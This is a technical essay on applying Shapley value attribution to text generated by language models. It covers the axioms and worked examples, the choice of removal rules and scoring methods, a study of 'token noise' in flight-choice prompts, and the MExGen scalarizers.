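# Shapley value attribution for text generated by language models

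## Shapley values and the choices needed to apply them to generated text

Shapley value attribution divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. The method comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how the members of a group might share what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, and researchers have since applied it to economic and political models (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008). In the version for language models, the group's members are words, sentences or passages of the prompt, and the earnings are a number computed from the model's reply. Someone debugging a summary that contains an invented fact would want such credits, as would a safety researcher looking for the part of a prompt that set off a harmful reply (Nguyen, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, 2026).

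### How a language model assigns a probability to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* by Mindful Modeler takes the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which makes eight tokens. The most probable next token is "No", with a log-probability of −1.018, or about 36%. (Logarithms here are natural ones. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower numbers mean less likely tokens.)

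To produce a whole reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The tokens generated so far form the *prefix* for the next prediction. The probability of the reply is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply of T tokens, yₜ is its t-th token, and the last symbol in the formula is the prefix before yₜ.

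### The Shapley value and its axioms

Call the parts of the text that can receive credit *units*, and let U be the set of all n of them. A *coalition* S is a subset of the units that stays in place while the analyst removes the others. The *value function* v gives each coalition a number, such as the log-probability of a certain reply. Its value with every unit removed, v(∅), is the *base value*. The Shapley value of unit i is then

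$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in v when unit i joins S. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orderings of the units in which exactly the members of S come before i, because those members can be ordered in |S|! ways and the units after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The Shapley value can therefore also be computed by starting with every unit removed, restoring the units one at a time, recording how much v changes when unit i returns, and averaging that change over all orderings.

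Four properties, or axioms, recommend this way of sharing.

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole difference between the full input and the empty one, Σφᵢ(v) = v(U) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: units that add the same amount everywhere get the same credit. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: a unit that never changes anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
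- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their credits, φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w).

Efficiency follows from the procedure with orderings. In any one ordering, the changes in value sum to v(U) − v(∅), so the credits, which average those changes over all orderings, have the same sum. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero because a group with no members earns nothing. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) leave v(∅) unchanged because an empty string is still a valid input to a language model. Subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's value would set the base value to zero without changing any of the credits.

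*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates the theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. Some lists have three axioms, including the one in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, where a broader form of efficiency also covers null players. The proof starts with a game whose value is 1 if every unit in a group T is present and 0 otherwise. Units outside T are null players and get nothing. Units inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1/|T|. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the credits for every such function.

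### A two-word example

Suppose a film review contains the words "not" (N) and "good" (G), and a model has replied that the review is "negative". Let v be the log-probability of that one-token reply. The invented values for this example are v(∅) = −3, v(N) = −2.5, v(G) = −4 and v(NG) = −1. The two words have two possible orderings.

| Ordering | Added by "not" | Added by "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
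| "not" first | −2.5 − (−3) = 0.5 | −1 − (−2.5) = 1.5 | 2 |
| "good" first | −1 − (−4) = 3 | −4 − (−3) = −1 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |

The credits are 1.75 for "not" and 0.25 for "good", which sum to 2, the increase from −3 to −1. "Good" on its own makes the reply "negative" less likely, but its credit is slightly positive because it makes that reply much more likely when "not" is present.

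*Leave-one-out*, a simpler and older method, removes each unit alone from the full input and records the drop, v(U) − v(U ∖ {i}). For the review, it gives 3 to "not" and 1.5 to "good". These total 4.5, more than twice the actual change of 2. Alone, "not" adds 0.5 and "good" adds −1, but together they add 2. The extra 2.5 is a joint effect, which game theorists call an *interaction*. The Shapley value splits it equally, so "not" gets 0.5 + 1.25 and "good" gets −1 + 1.25. Removing either word removes the whole interaction, so leave-one-out counts the 2.5 twice.

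Leave-one-out is still useful. It needs only n + 1 evaluations of v, and it measures exactly what happens when one unit is removed. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that no method can do better at finding the single source whose removal most lowers a reply's log-probability, since leave-one-out measures that drop directly. It does badly when two passages carry the same fact, because removing one changes nothing as long as the other remains, so both score zero.

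### From games to machine learning

Statisticians were using Shapley values to divide a regression model's explanatory power among its variables as early as 1987, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). Later work applied Shapley values to single predictions and estimated the values by sampling instead of computing the full sum.

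The method became widely known through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each input feature that is present. They then proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values meet three requirements: the numbers add up to the model's actual output, absent features get zero, and a feature's credit does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. The base value is the model's average prediction, and the analyst removes a feature by treating its value as unknown and averaging over it. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, a 2022 review by Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, describes 41 approaches derived from SHAP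 or directly from Shapley values.

Most of that work concerned models with one number to explain, so there was no need to choose which output to explain. Mosca and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier that receives the sentence "Sorry! I wish that went better". The classifier's average output is 0.5, its output for this sentence is 0.29, and the credits assigned to the words account for the difference.

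A language model predicting a single next token is in the same position, with a vocabulary in place of a list of classes. But if the reply to the eight-token question about the Krusty Krab has six tokens, there are six predictions and 8 × 6 = 48 credits, one for each question token in each prediction. The earlier output tokens are also inputs to the later predictions, so an analyst has to decide whether they may receive credit too. There are also too many possible replies to list. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the main obstacle to applying the usual method to generated text, because a classifier returns a score for every class, whereas a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10⁵³ different ten-token sequences.

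### Five choices

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and leave-one-out, differ in only three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarize each feature's influence. Using Shapley values settles the third choice, at least in principle. For generated text, five decisions remain: the units, the removal rule, the score, how to combine output tokens, and the estimation method.

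Units may be tokens, words, sentences, whole documents or, in some studies, steps of reasoning. Very small units are often awkward. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets users group tokens, because changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces the name of a city that does not exist. The analyst can also keep parts of the prompt fixed, for instance the question, and divide credit among the retrieved documents only.

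How the text is divided into units affects the credits even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a feature that exactly duplicates another. If "good" occurred twice in the film review, and the second occurrence added nothing once the first was present, their algebra gives "not" a credit of 2.17 instead of 1.75. Each "good" would get a negative credit of −0.08, compared with 0.25 for the single "good", and the total would still be 2.

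The *removal rule* specifies what happens to a unit outside the coalition. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete it, noting that a placeholder would also have been possible, while Enouen and colleagues replace it with a padding token. Captum, the tool of Miglani and colleagues, accepts plausible substitutes, and one of its examples replaces Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, with Sarah, a doctor from Seattle. The credit for "Palm Coast" then measures the effect of that city compared with Seattle, and the base value is calculated from a complete sentence about a different person. Deletion compares the city with no city at all, but it leaves a sentence that would rarely occur in the model's input, and this damage can itself change the output.

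### Scoring the old reply or generating a new one

There are two main ways to compute the score that v returns. *Fixed-reply scoring* keeps the original reply y and computes its log-probability under each reduced prompt, v(S) = log p(y | x_S), where x_S is the prompt with only the units in S kept. Programmers also call this teacher forcing, because they feed the model the original tokens one by one, regardless of what it would have generated. *Regeneration* has the model write a new reply to each reduced prompt and compares it with the original. For example, *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses the cosine similarity between word-frequency vectors of the two replies.

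According to Nguyen, these procedures measure different things, and it is easy to construct cases where their results differ. Suppose removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of the answer "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.55. Fixed-reply scoring records this drop, but if the software always picks the most probable token, regeneration returns "Paris" both times and shows no change. In another case, the model gives the same answer in different words when part of the prompt is removed. The fixed-reply score falls because the original wording has become improbable, while a comparison of meanings would find little change.

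The choice between fixed-reply scoring and regeneration often depends on what access the model allows. Fixed-reply scoring needs the probabilities of given tokens, but some commercial models return only text. Regeneration works with text alone, but it needs a rule for turning each reply into a number. If the software samples its tokens, the same coalition can also receive a different value on each run.

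The documentation of the SHAP software library includes both procedures. In SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, a small summarization model condenses a news article into a sentence that begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies says". The first run scores this fixed summary. For the token "New", the log odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement) are −6.11 with the article masked and −1.22 with the full article present. The credits for the article's 32 passages sum to the difference, 4.89, as efficiency requires. The largest credit, 1.06, goes to a passage saying that Davies had succeeded a deposed predecessor, which is a sensible reason to call him new.

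The second run treats the model as one that returns only text. The model writes a fresh summary of each masked article, and the software estimates how likely the original summary is given the fresh one. The example uses the same summarization model for this estimate, but another model could be used. In this run, a passage about three players who had joined a French club receives the most credit for "New", 0.33, after receiving almost none in the first run. The passage about the deposed predecessor drops to 0.26. This is one token of one summary, and the second run also masks the text differently, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole shift. Still, the two lists would give a reader different ideas of why the model wrote "New".

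### Combining the output tokens

With the reply fixed, linearity gives a convenient answer to the problem of many output tokens. Define one value function for each token of the reply, vₜ(S), as the log-probability of yₜ given the reduced prompt and the original prefix. By the factorization, v(S) = Σₜ vₜ(S). What unit i adds to v in any coalition is then the sum of what it adds to each vₜ, and the weights in the Shapley formula are the same for every t. Hence

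$$\phi_i\Bigl(\sum_{t} v_t\Bigr) = \sum_{t} \phi_i(v_t)$$

In the film example, suppose the reply is "negative" followed by a full stop. The log-probability of the full stop is −0.5 for the empty review, −0.5 with "not", −0.4 with "good" and −0.2 with both, which gives credits of 0.1 for "not" and 0.2 for "good". Adding these to the earlier credits gives 1.85 and 0.45, the same totals as calculating credits directly from the summed log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, rely on this identity when they add up the token-by-token credits of one SHAP algorithm to compare it with methods that score a whole reply. The identity holds only if the units, removal rule and fixed prefix stay the same throughout. It fails for the plain probability of the reply, because that is a product of the tokens' probabilities, not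 a sum.

Adding up a prompt detail's Shapley credits across several output words can hide strong effects, because positive and negative credits cancel. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and computed credits for the three hobbies in the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". "Palm Coast" received 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. It had the strongest effect of any detail in the prompt on both golfing and hiking, yet its credits add up to −0.07, compared with 0.59 for "lawyer". Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the city hardly mattered.

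### Estimating the credits

The last choice is how to keep the computation manageable. With n units there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so the 32 passages of the rugby article have about 4.3 billion, and each one requires at least one run of the model. In practice, analysts evaluate a sample. The simplest method draws random orderings and averages what each unit adds, which gives the right answer on average, though any single estimate has sampling error. Mindful Modeler puts the minimum at a couple of hundred model calls. Methods that need fewer runs assume some structure in v, for instance that only a few interactions matter.

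### What the axioms leave open

People often cite the uniqueness theorem as a reason to prefer Shapley values to other credits, but it applies only after someone has chosen v. Given the four values in the film example, only one division satisfies the axioms, but the axioms give no reason to measure log-probability. With plain probability as the score, the four values become roughly 0.050, 0.082, 0.018 and 0.368. The credits are then 0.19 for "not" and 0.13 for "good", which raises the share of "good" from one eighth to two fifths. Both divisions satisfy the axioms. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found the same dependence in simple statistical classifiers. The most important feature and the sign of a credit could both change depending on whether they explained the probability, the log odds or the final yes-or-no decision.

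Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, go further and argue that the variety of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". In one of their examples, a model computes y² and ignores its other input, x. The input to be explained, x = 5 and y = 5, is very rare in the data. Nearly all other cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. If v(S) is the average output over the cases that match the known features, knowing that x = 5 implies that y = 5 and raises v from 2.5 to 25. Knowing y has the same effect, so each feature gets 11.25. No axiom is violated, because x is not a null player in v, even though the model ignores it.

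"Meaningless" seems too strong, since the theorem still guarantees a consistent division of whatever v measures. But the example does apply to text. If a removal rule fills each gap with words that are likely in the context, a word the model ignores can receive credit because it makes a missing word easier to guess. That credit is an error if the analyst wants to know which words the model uses, but it belongs in the result if the analyst wants to know how much information each word carries about the reply.

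## Removing words from a prompt: the token-noise study

Some market researchers now put survey questions to language models instead of customers. In a discrete choice experiment, for example, a respondent picks one of two products that differ in price and quality, and researchers infer from many such choices what people are willing to pay for. A model can stand in for the respondent only if its choices depend on the products. Behnam Mohammadi, then a doctoral student in marketing at Carnegie Mellon University, used Shapley values to test whether they do in a working paper of March 2024. Mohammadi (2025) gives an updated account of the experiment in *Human-AI Interaction in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*.

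### The flight question

The prompt offered two flights between the same cities. Flight A cost $400 and took 7 hours, and flight B cost $600 and took 5. Mohammadi turned the prompt into a template with 32 fields, most of them single words. Two fields, reserved for the word "only" before each price, stayed empty in this experiment, which left 30 units. Punctuation and an instruction about the answer format stayed in every version of the prompt, so they could not receive credit.

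To remove a unit, Mohammadi put an underscore in its field. The value function was the probability of the answer "A", minus the same probability when every field held an underscore:

$$v(S) = p(\text{A} \mid x_S) - p(\text{A} \mid x_\varnothing)$$

The base value is therefore zero. Mohammadi did not need to combine output tokens, because the answer is a single label, or sample replies, because the probability comes straight from the model. Mohammadi estimated the credits from random orderings, restoring one field at a time.

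The study used three sizes of Meta's Llama chat model, which newer models have since overtaken. In the largest, the three highest credits (ignoring sign) went to "flights" in the opening sentence and to the word "Flight" before each of the two labels. One "Flight" had a credit of about −0.13, so restoring it lowered the probability of "A" by 13 percentage points on average. The opening "The" had almost as much influence as the price of flight B. Prices, travel times and labels also had fairly high credits, so they affected the choice too, and the two smaller models showed a similar pattern. Mohammadi named the effect *token noise*, meaning that words carrying little information about the options have a large influence on the choice.

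In a second experiment, Mohammadi tested for framing, the human tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Mohammadi put "only" in front of flight B's price of $600. The probability of "B" rose, and "only" received a credit of −0.08, or 8 points towards "B". The other credits kept roughly the same proportions, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between the two profiles, although the price of flight A rose from 2.8% of the total to 4.6%. Mohammadi then changed "Flight" to "Option" and "Costs" to "Priced at" in the prompt with "only". The apparent framing effect disappeared, and "B" lost some probability.

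Mohammadi took this as a reason to doubt that the framing effect existed. The comparison cannot support that doubt, because the prompt with "only" was also reworded from the original. Isolating the effect of "only" requires two prompts that are otherwise identical.

### What the underscores contribute

Computing the credit for "flights" requires running the model on many prompts that consist largely of underscores. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. In a prompt of n units, (n−1)!/(s!(n−1−s)!) coalitions of size s exclude unit i, and each has weight s!(n−1−s)!/n!, so together they have weight 1/n. With 30 units, removing a word from the otherwise complete prompt therefore has one thirtieth of the weight in that word's credit. Prompts in which most of the other words are underscores have half of the weight.

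In a prompt with words removed, "flights" may be the only clue to the subject, while "$400" means little without the words around it. In the complete prompt, the other words make the subject obvious. "Flights" could therefore receive high credit even if it hardly mattered in the question as Mohammadi wrote it.

This is a case of the *out-of-distribution* objection to removal methods. Training shapes a model's behaviour on text that resembles its training data, so its output on very different text may reflect the strangeness of that text more than the role of the missing word. Token noise might therefore be a property of the models or an effect of the underscores.

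### Ways to remove a word

A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and keeps track of the token's position in the text. In every layer, a mechanism called attention then lets each position use information from the positions before it. An analyst can intervene at any of these stages to remove a word, such as "not" in "The film was not good".

Deletion removes the word from the text and runs the tokenizer on what remains. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" gives "The film was good", with "good" one position earlier. The new sentence is grammatical but means the opposite, so the credit for "not" partly measures the effect of praising the film. Deleting "film" instead gives "The was not good", which is ungrammatical. However, deletion adds no foreign symbol, and it works well for large units because a prompt with one of its five documents missing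 is still an ordinary prompt.

A mask symbol marks the gap, as in "The film was _ good". The later words keep their positions if the symbol takes up as many tokens as the word it replaces. But the symbol is itself text, and underscores often appear in forms, quizzes and code, where they can mean a blank to fill in or part of a name.

Padding tokens make the texts in a batch equally long. Attention normally skips them, so the model may learn nothing in training about a padding token in the middle of a sentence. If an analyst replaces "not" with a padding token and leaves attention to it switched on, the model processes an embedding with no settled meaning. Some programmers use the end-of-text token for padding, which is worse because that token means a document has just ended.

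To remove "not" with a zero embedding, the analyst tokenizes the sentence as usual and then sets the embedding of "not" to zero before the first layer. The sentence keeps its length, but no real token has this embedding. Attention weights sum to 1, and the zeroed position can still receive some of that weight, so the model doesn't necessarily ignore it.

Blocking attention leaves the word in the text but stops other positions from using it. The software sets the attention scores for "not" to minus infinity, which makes its weights zero, and the remaining weights grow to sum to 1 again. The block has to cover every later position in every layer, or "good" could pick up information from "not" and pass it on. This method needs no substitute word, but it leaves a gap in the sequence of positions and requires access to the model's internals.

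Sampling substitutes means filling the gap with words that fit, such as "very", "quite" or "not" itself, and averaging the value over several draws. The prompts stay natural, but each coalition needs several runs. The method also needs a model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, since a next-token predictor conditions only on the words to the left. Words can get credit only because they help predict a missing word, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of the model that computes y². Drawing random tokens from the vocabulary takes much less compute but produces gibberish.

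Many users rely on their software's default for this choice. The text masker in the SHAP library uses the tokenizer's mask token if there is one. Many tokenizers for next-token models have none, so the masker writes "..." instead and merges neighbouring gaps into a single "...". A fully masked article becomes one "...", and when only some words are masked, the remaining words shift position much as they do under deletion.

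By default, Captum replaces an absent template field with an empty string, which amounts to deleting it. In a plain sequence of tokens, it replaces each absent token with the token whose ID is 0. Captum's documentation describes 0 as a common ID for the "unknown" token, but in GPT-2's vocabulary it is the exclamation mark, so a user who keeps the default with GPT-2 compares the prompt with a row of exclamation marks.

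### The film review under a second rule

Changing how words are removed can reverse their ranking, even in the two-word film review, where the credits were 1.75 for "not" and 0.25 for "good". Suppose those values came from deleting words, and the analyst now replaces removed words with a mask symbol instead. The value of the complete review stays at −1 because nothing is missing from it, but the other three values may change. In this invented case, v(N) stays the same, while v(∅) rises from −3 to −1.5 and v(G) from −4 to −2, perhaps because a review with visible gaps looks like a bad one.

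| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | −3 | −1.5 |
| v(N) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| v(G) | −4 | −2 |
| v(NG) | −1 | −1 |
| Credit for "not" | 1.75 | 0 |
| Credit for "good" | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Under the second rule, "not" adds −2.5 − (−1.5) = −1 when it comes first and −1 − (−2) = 1 when it comes second, for an average of 0. "Good" adds −0.5 when it comes first and 1.5 when it comes second, for an average of 0.5. The credits sum to 0.5, the difference between the full review and the masked one, so efficiency holds.

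Changing what the review is compared with reduces the credit for "not" from seven eighths to zero, although the model, the review and the reply are the same in both columns. The two columns therefore measure different things. Even with zero credit, "not" isn't a null player, because it changes the value in both orderings and the two changes cancel.

### Whether a model can have a symbol for absence

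Two papers from 2026 take opposite views of mask tokens. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They asked each model multiple-choice questions under templates that differed only in details such as "Answers" and "ANSWERS". For each template they masked the words of the question and the options in every combination, and computed the interaction of each set of words S:

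$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

For "not" and "good" under the first rule, this gives −1 + 2.5 + 4 − 3 = 2.5, the joint effect that the Shapley value splits equally. In the case studies, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable between templates even when the model's answer stayed the same. An interaction counted as unstable if its sign flipped or its size more than doubled or more than halved.

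Qin and colleagues used a mask token chosen for each model, which they argue cancels the meaning of a word "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". That claim would be reasonable for a model like BERT, which was trained largely by guessing words hidden behind a mask token. The models in this study are next-token predictors, and ordinary next-token training doesn't include that task. The string "[MASK]" occurs in web pages about BERT, but as a technical term. A newly added mask token would start untrained.

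The paper's mathematics cannot fill this gap. Its central theorem states that the interactions add up to the model's exact output on every masked input. This follows from the definition of I_S, so it holds for any function of the coalitions, even if the masked inputs are nonsense. Qin and colleagues also found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduce the outputs closely. This shows that the models respond to masked text in a regular way, which a model can do even when the text is strange.

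Other evidence in the paper is more favourable. Models with less stable interactions also gave less consistent answers across templates. Measuring this consistency involves no masking, so some of the instability must come from the models themselves. The study also left the templates intact, so even a fully masked question still came with its answer format.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the opposite position. They work at Guide Labs, the company that built the language model Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* model, which means that during training each token is replaced with a mask token with some probability t between 0 and 1, and the model learns to restore the originals. They consider an attribution valid only if the model's training covered the altered inputs that the attribution relies on. They therefore reject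 zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks for ordinary models, arguing that next-token prediction provides no "natural absence-of-information baseline".

Masked training has a close mathematical link to the Shapley value, which supports their case. Suppose t is uniformly distributed, and consider the n − 1 units other than i. The probability that exactly the s members of S escape masking is

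$$\int_0^1 t^{\,n-1-s}(1-t)^s\,dt = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

This is the weight of S in the Shapley formula. Training with uniform t therefore shows the model each coalition with probability equal to its Shapley weight, including the nearly empty coalitions, where underscores work poorly.

Still, a mask token in a diffusion model marks a place where some token belongs and the model must guess it, so masking a word does not quite remove it. Given "The film was [MASK] good", the model can infer that the gap probably holds "very" or "not". The base value then reflects these informed guesses, much as it does with sampled substitutes.

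Next-token models train on documents of every length, with and without any given passage, so deleting a whole passage usually leaves familiar input. Madsen and colleagues therefore also overstate their case if they mean that these models have no natural way to represent missing text. Their objection is much stronger for single words, since hardly any training text has a random half of its words missing. But an input's unfamiliarity does not show how much it distorts the credits, so measuring the distortion requires comparing removal rules on the same prompts.

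### Measured differences between removal rules

Mohammadi has made such a comparison. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) is the same working paper, rewritten in 2026 with four newer models: Muse Glimmer from Meta, Qwen 3.8 27B, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (12B and 31B). The flight question now has 49 units, including line breaks and some punctuation, and sixteen versions with different prices and travel times. An underscore still replaces each missing word, but missing line breaks and separate punctuation marks get no placeholder. The score is the log odds of "A" against "B". Each prompt requires 1,000 random orderings, or about 50,000 evaluations.

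For each prompt, Mohammadi computes the *attribute share*, the fraction of total absolute credit that goes to the two prices and two travel times. The median share was 8.6% for Muse Glimmer, 19.1% for Qwen, 26.3% for Gemma 4 12B and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. If all 49 units had credits of equal size, the share would be 8.2%.

However, the definition of noise has changed since the first study. In 2024 Mohammadi counted the labels "A" and "B" as informative, but the attribute share now excludes them. When Mohammadi added the labels and other content words, such as "flights" and "costs", to the informative group, Qwen's median share rose to 75.7%.

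For Qwen, Mohammadi repeated all sixteen word-level analyses with other replacements for missing words, and separately with other scores. The table compares the 784 resulting credits with the originals. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no relation.

| Version | Median attribute share | Credits with the same sign | Median rank correlation |
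|---|---|---|---|
| Underscore, log odds | 19.1% | | |
| Empty string | 24.6% | 556 (71%) | 0.67 |
| Random tokens, five draws | 19.4% to 23.3% | 554 to 586 (71% to 75%) | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Underscore, probability of "A" | 16.4% | 695 (89%) | 0.94 |
| Underscore, log-probability of "A" | 24.2% | 684 (87%) | 0.94 |

The attribute share stays low in every row, so the broad finding does not depend on the underscore. The credits of individual words are much less stable. With a different replacement, more than a quarter of them change sign, compared with about half expected by chance. Changing the score affects the ranking far less, but some of that difference is probably sampling error, because Mohammadi computed the last two rows from the same model outputs as the original credits. Many credits are also close to zero, where a small error can flip the sign. Even so, a statement such as "this word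 pushed the model towards flight A" needs to specify the removal rule.

The comparison does not rule out a bias shared by all three rules. Underscores, deletions and random tokens all produce unnatural prompts when most of the words are missing. If a nearly empty prompt inflates the credit given to instructions and labels, regardless of what fills the gaps, all three rules would produce a misleadingly low attribute share.

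Mohammadi's detailed results for one question suggest that this happens to some extent. Muse Glimmer had to choose between flight A, at $200 and 5 hours, and flight B, at $350 and 2 hours. For each unit, Mohammadi reports the Shapley value, the effect of adding the unit to a prompt of underscores, and the unit's effect in the complete prompt. Positive numbers favour "A".

| Unit | Shapley value | Added to underscores | Effect in the complete prompt |
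|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

The "B." that ends the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B." has the highest Shapley value. It has its strongest effect when every other token is an underscore and "B" is the only answer option left, a case no researcher would ask about. In the complete prompt, the prices and travel times matter about as much as "B." does, although their Shapley values are several times smaller. The price of $350 even has a slightly negative value, although in the complete prompt it clearly favours "A", the cheaper flight.

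Yet the largest effect in the last column still comes from "or", a word with no information about either flight. Replacing it with an underscore shifts the log odds by 3.06, more than removing any price or travel time.

### Evidence that involves no removal

Some of Mohammadi's tests leave every word in place. Adding five blank lines after the same question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. Adding four invisible characters raised Muse Glimmer's probability from 0.438 to 0.531, making the cheaper flight its more likely answer. Blank lines after a flight question had also made a model's choice probabilities change sharply in the earlier study.

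A larger test assigns Shapley values to edits of the prompt. Ten edits change the wording or layout without changing the offer, for example by turning "Flight" into "Option" or a comma into a semicolon. An eleventh changes the price of flight A by $150. There are 2,048 combinations, few enough to compute exact Shapley values, and each one is a complete question that a researcher might have written. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten wording and layout edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the sixteen versions of the question. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the ten edits together in three quarters of the versions. Although this compares one edit with ten, the ten should have had almost no effect.

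Mohammadi also used the edits to test framing, comparing each of the 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce with and without "only" before the lower price. For Muse Glimmer, "only" made the cheaper flight more likely in 347 wordings and less likely in 429, with no change in 248. The average effect was close to zero. The suspicion from 2024 was therefore right for this model and this question, since an experimenter could have found a framing effect, no effect or a reversed one, depending on the wording.

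The models themselves, including recent ones, are therefore sensitive to wording, but it is less clear whether word-by-word credits can locate that sensitivity. For each harmless edit, Mohammadi added up the absolute credits of the words it touches and compared the sum with the credit of the edit itself. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27 for the four models. Mohammadi points out that the two analyses change the prompt in different ways, so they can disagree without either being wrong. But the word credits would be little help to a researcher who wanted to know which rewordings would change the answer.

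### An experiment that could settle the question

There is still no test that changes how familiar the model is with text that has words removed, and as little else as possible. An experimenter could fine-tune a copy of a next-token model on texts in which a fixed symbol replaces random subsets of the words, from a few to nearly all. The copy would have to answer complete flight questions almost exactly as the original does, since otherwise the credits would describe a model that makes different decisions. The experimenter would then compute word credits for both models, using the same symbol to replace removed words.

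If "flights", "or" and "B." kept their high credits in the copy, unfamiliar input could not be the main cause, and token noise would reflect how the model uses these words. If the credit moved to the prices and travel times, the earlier result would have come largely from the removal rule. The harmless edits provide another check, because credits from the copy should correlate with the edits' effects more strongly than the present credits do (0.07 to 0.27).

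A version that requires no new training could use the next-token and diffusion models that Madsen and colleagues trained at a range of sizes to study scaling. Only the diffusion models learned a mask token. A difference in credits between the two kinds would be harder to interpret, though, because they also differ in how they use context and generate text.

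## Turning a reply into a number: MExGen and attribution to context

Mohammadi's flight question has a one-letter answer, so the probability of that letter can serve as the score. A summary of a news article has no such letter, so scoring it requires a function that turns the generated text into a number, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a *scalarizer*. Their framework, MExGen (Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models), offers six scalarizers. It assigns credit to parts of a document when a model has summarized the document or used it to answer a question. It removes parts by deleting them, and keeps the question and instructions in every version of the prompt.

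### Six scalarizers

*Log Prob* is fixed-reply scoring, except that it averages the log-probabilities of the reply's T tokens instead of summing them. Dividing by T makes long and short replies comparable and leaves the ranking of units within one reply unchanged. An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens is not enough for this scalarizer, because deleting units can make an original token too unlikely to be among those returned.

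The other five scalarizers need only text and rely on the model regenerating its reply. In the MExGen experiments, the model always picks the most probable token, which avoids the noise that random decoding adds when comparing replies.

- *Sim* converts each reply into a single embedding and takes the cosine similarity of the two.
- *BERT* uses BERTScore, which computes an embedding for every token in its context, matches the tokens of one reply with similar tokens in the other, and combines the similarities into one score.
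- *BART* uses BARTScore. A second language model receives the new reply as input, and the score is the average log-probability with which it would generate the original reply.
- *SUMM* does nearly the same with a summarization model. It reproduces the SHAP library's text-only procedure, the one behind the second run on the rugby article.
- *Log NLI* uses a model for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. The score is the log odds that the new reply follows from the original. The experiments also check the reverse direction and combine the two probabilities.

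Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example in which a model reads a passage about Beyoncé and is asked where she was born. It answers, "She was born and raised in Houston." Removing "and raised" from the passage changes the answer to "She was born in Houston" and lowers the score from 1 to 0.4. When the whole second sentence is removed, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the score is 0.01. The words "and raised" would receive substantial credit even though the shorter answer is still correct, because these scalarizers measure how much of the reply is preserved, whether or not the lost part mattered to the question.

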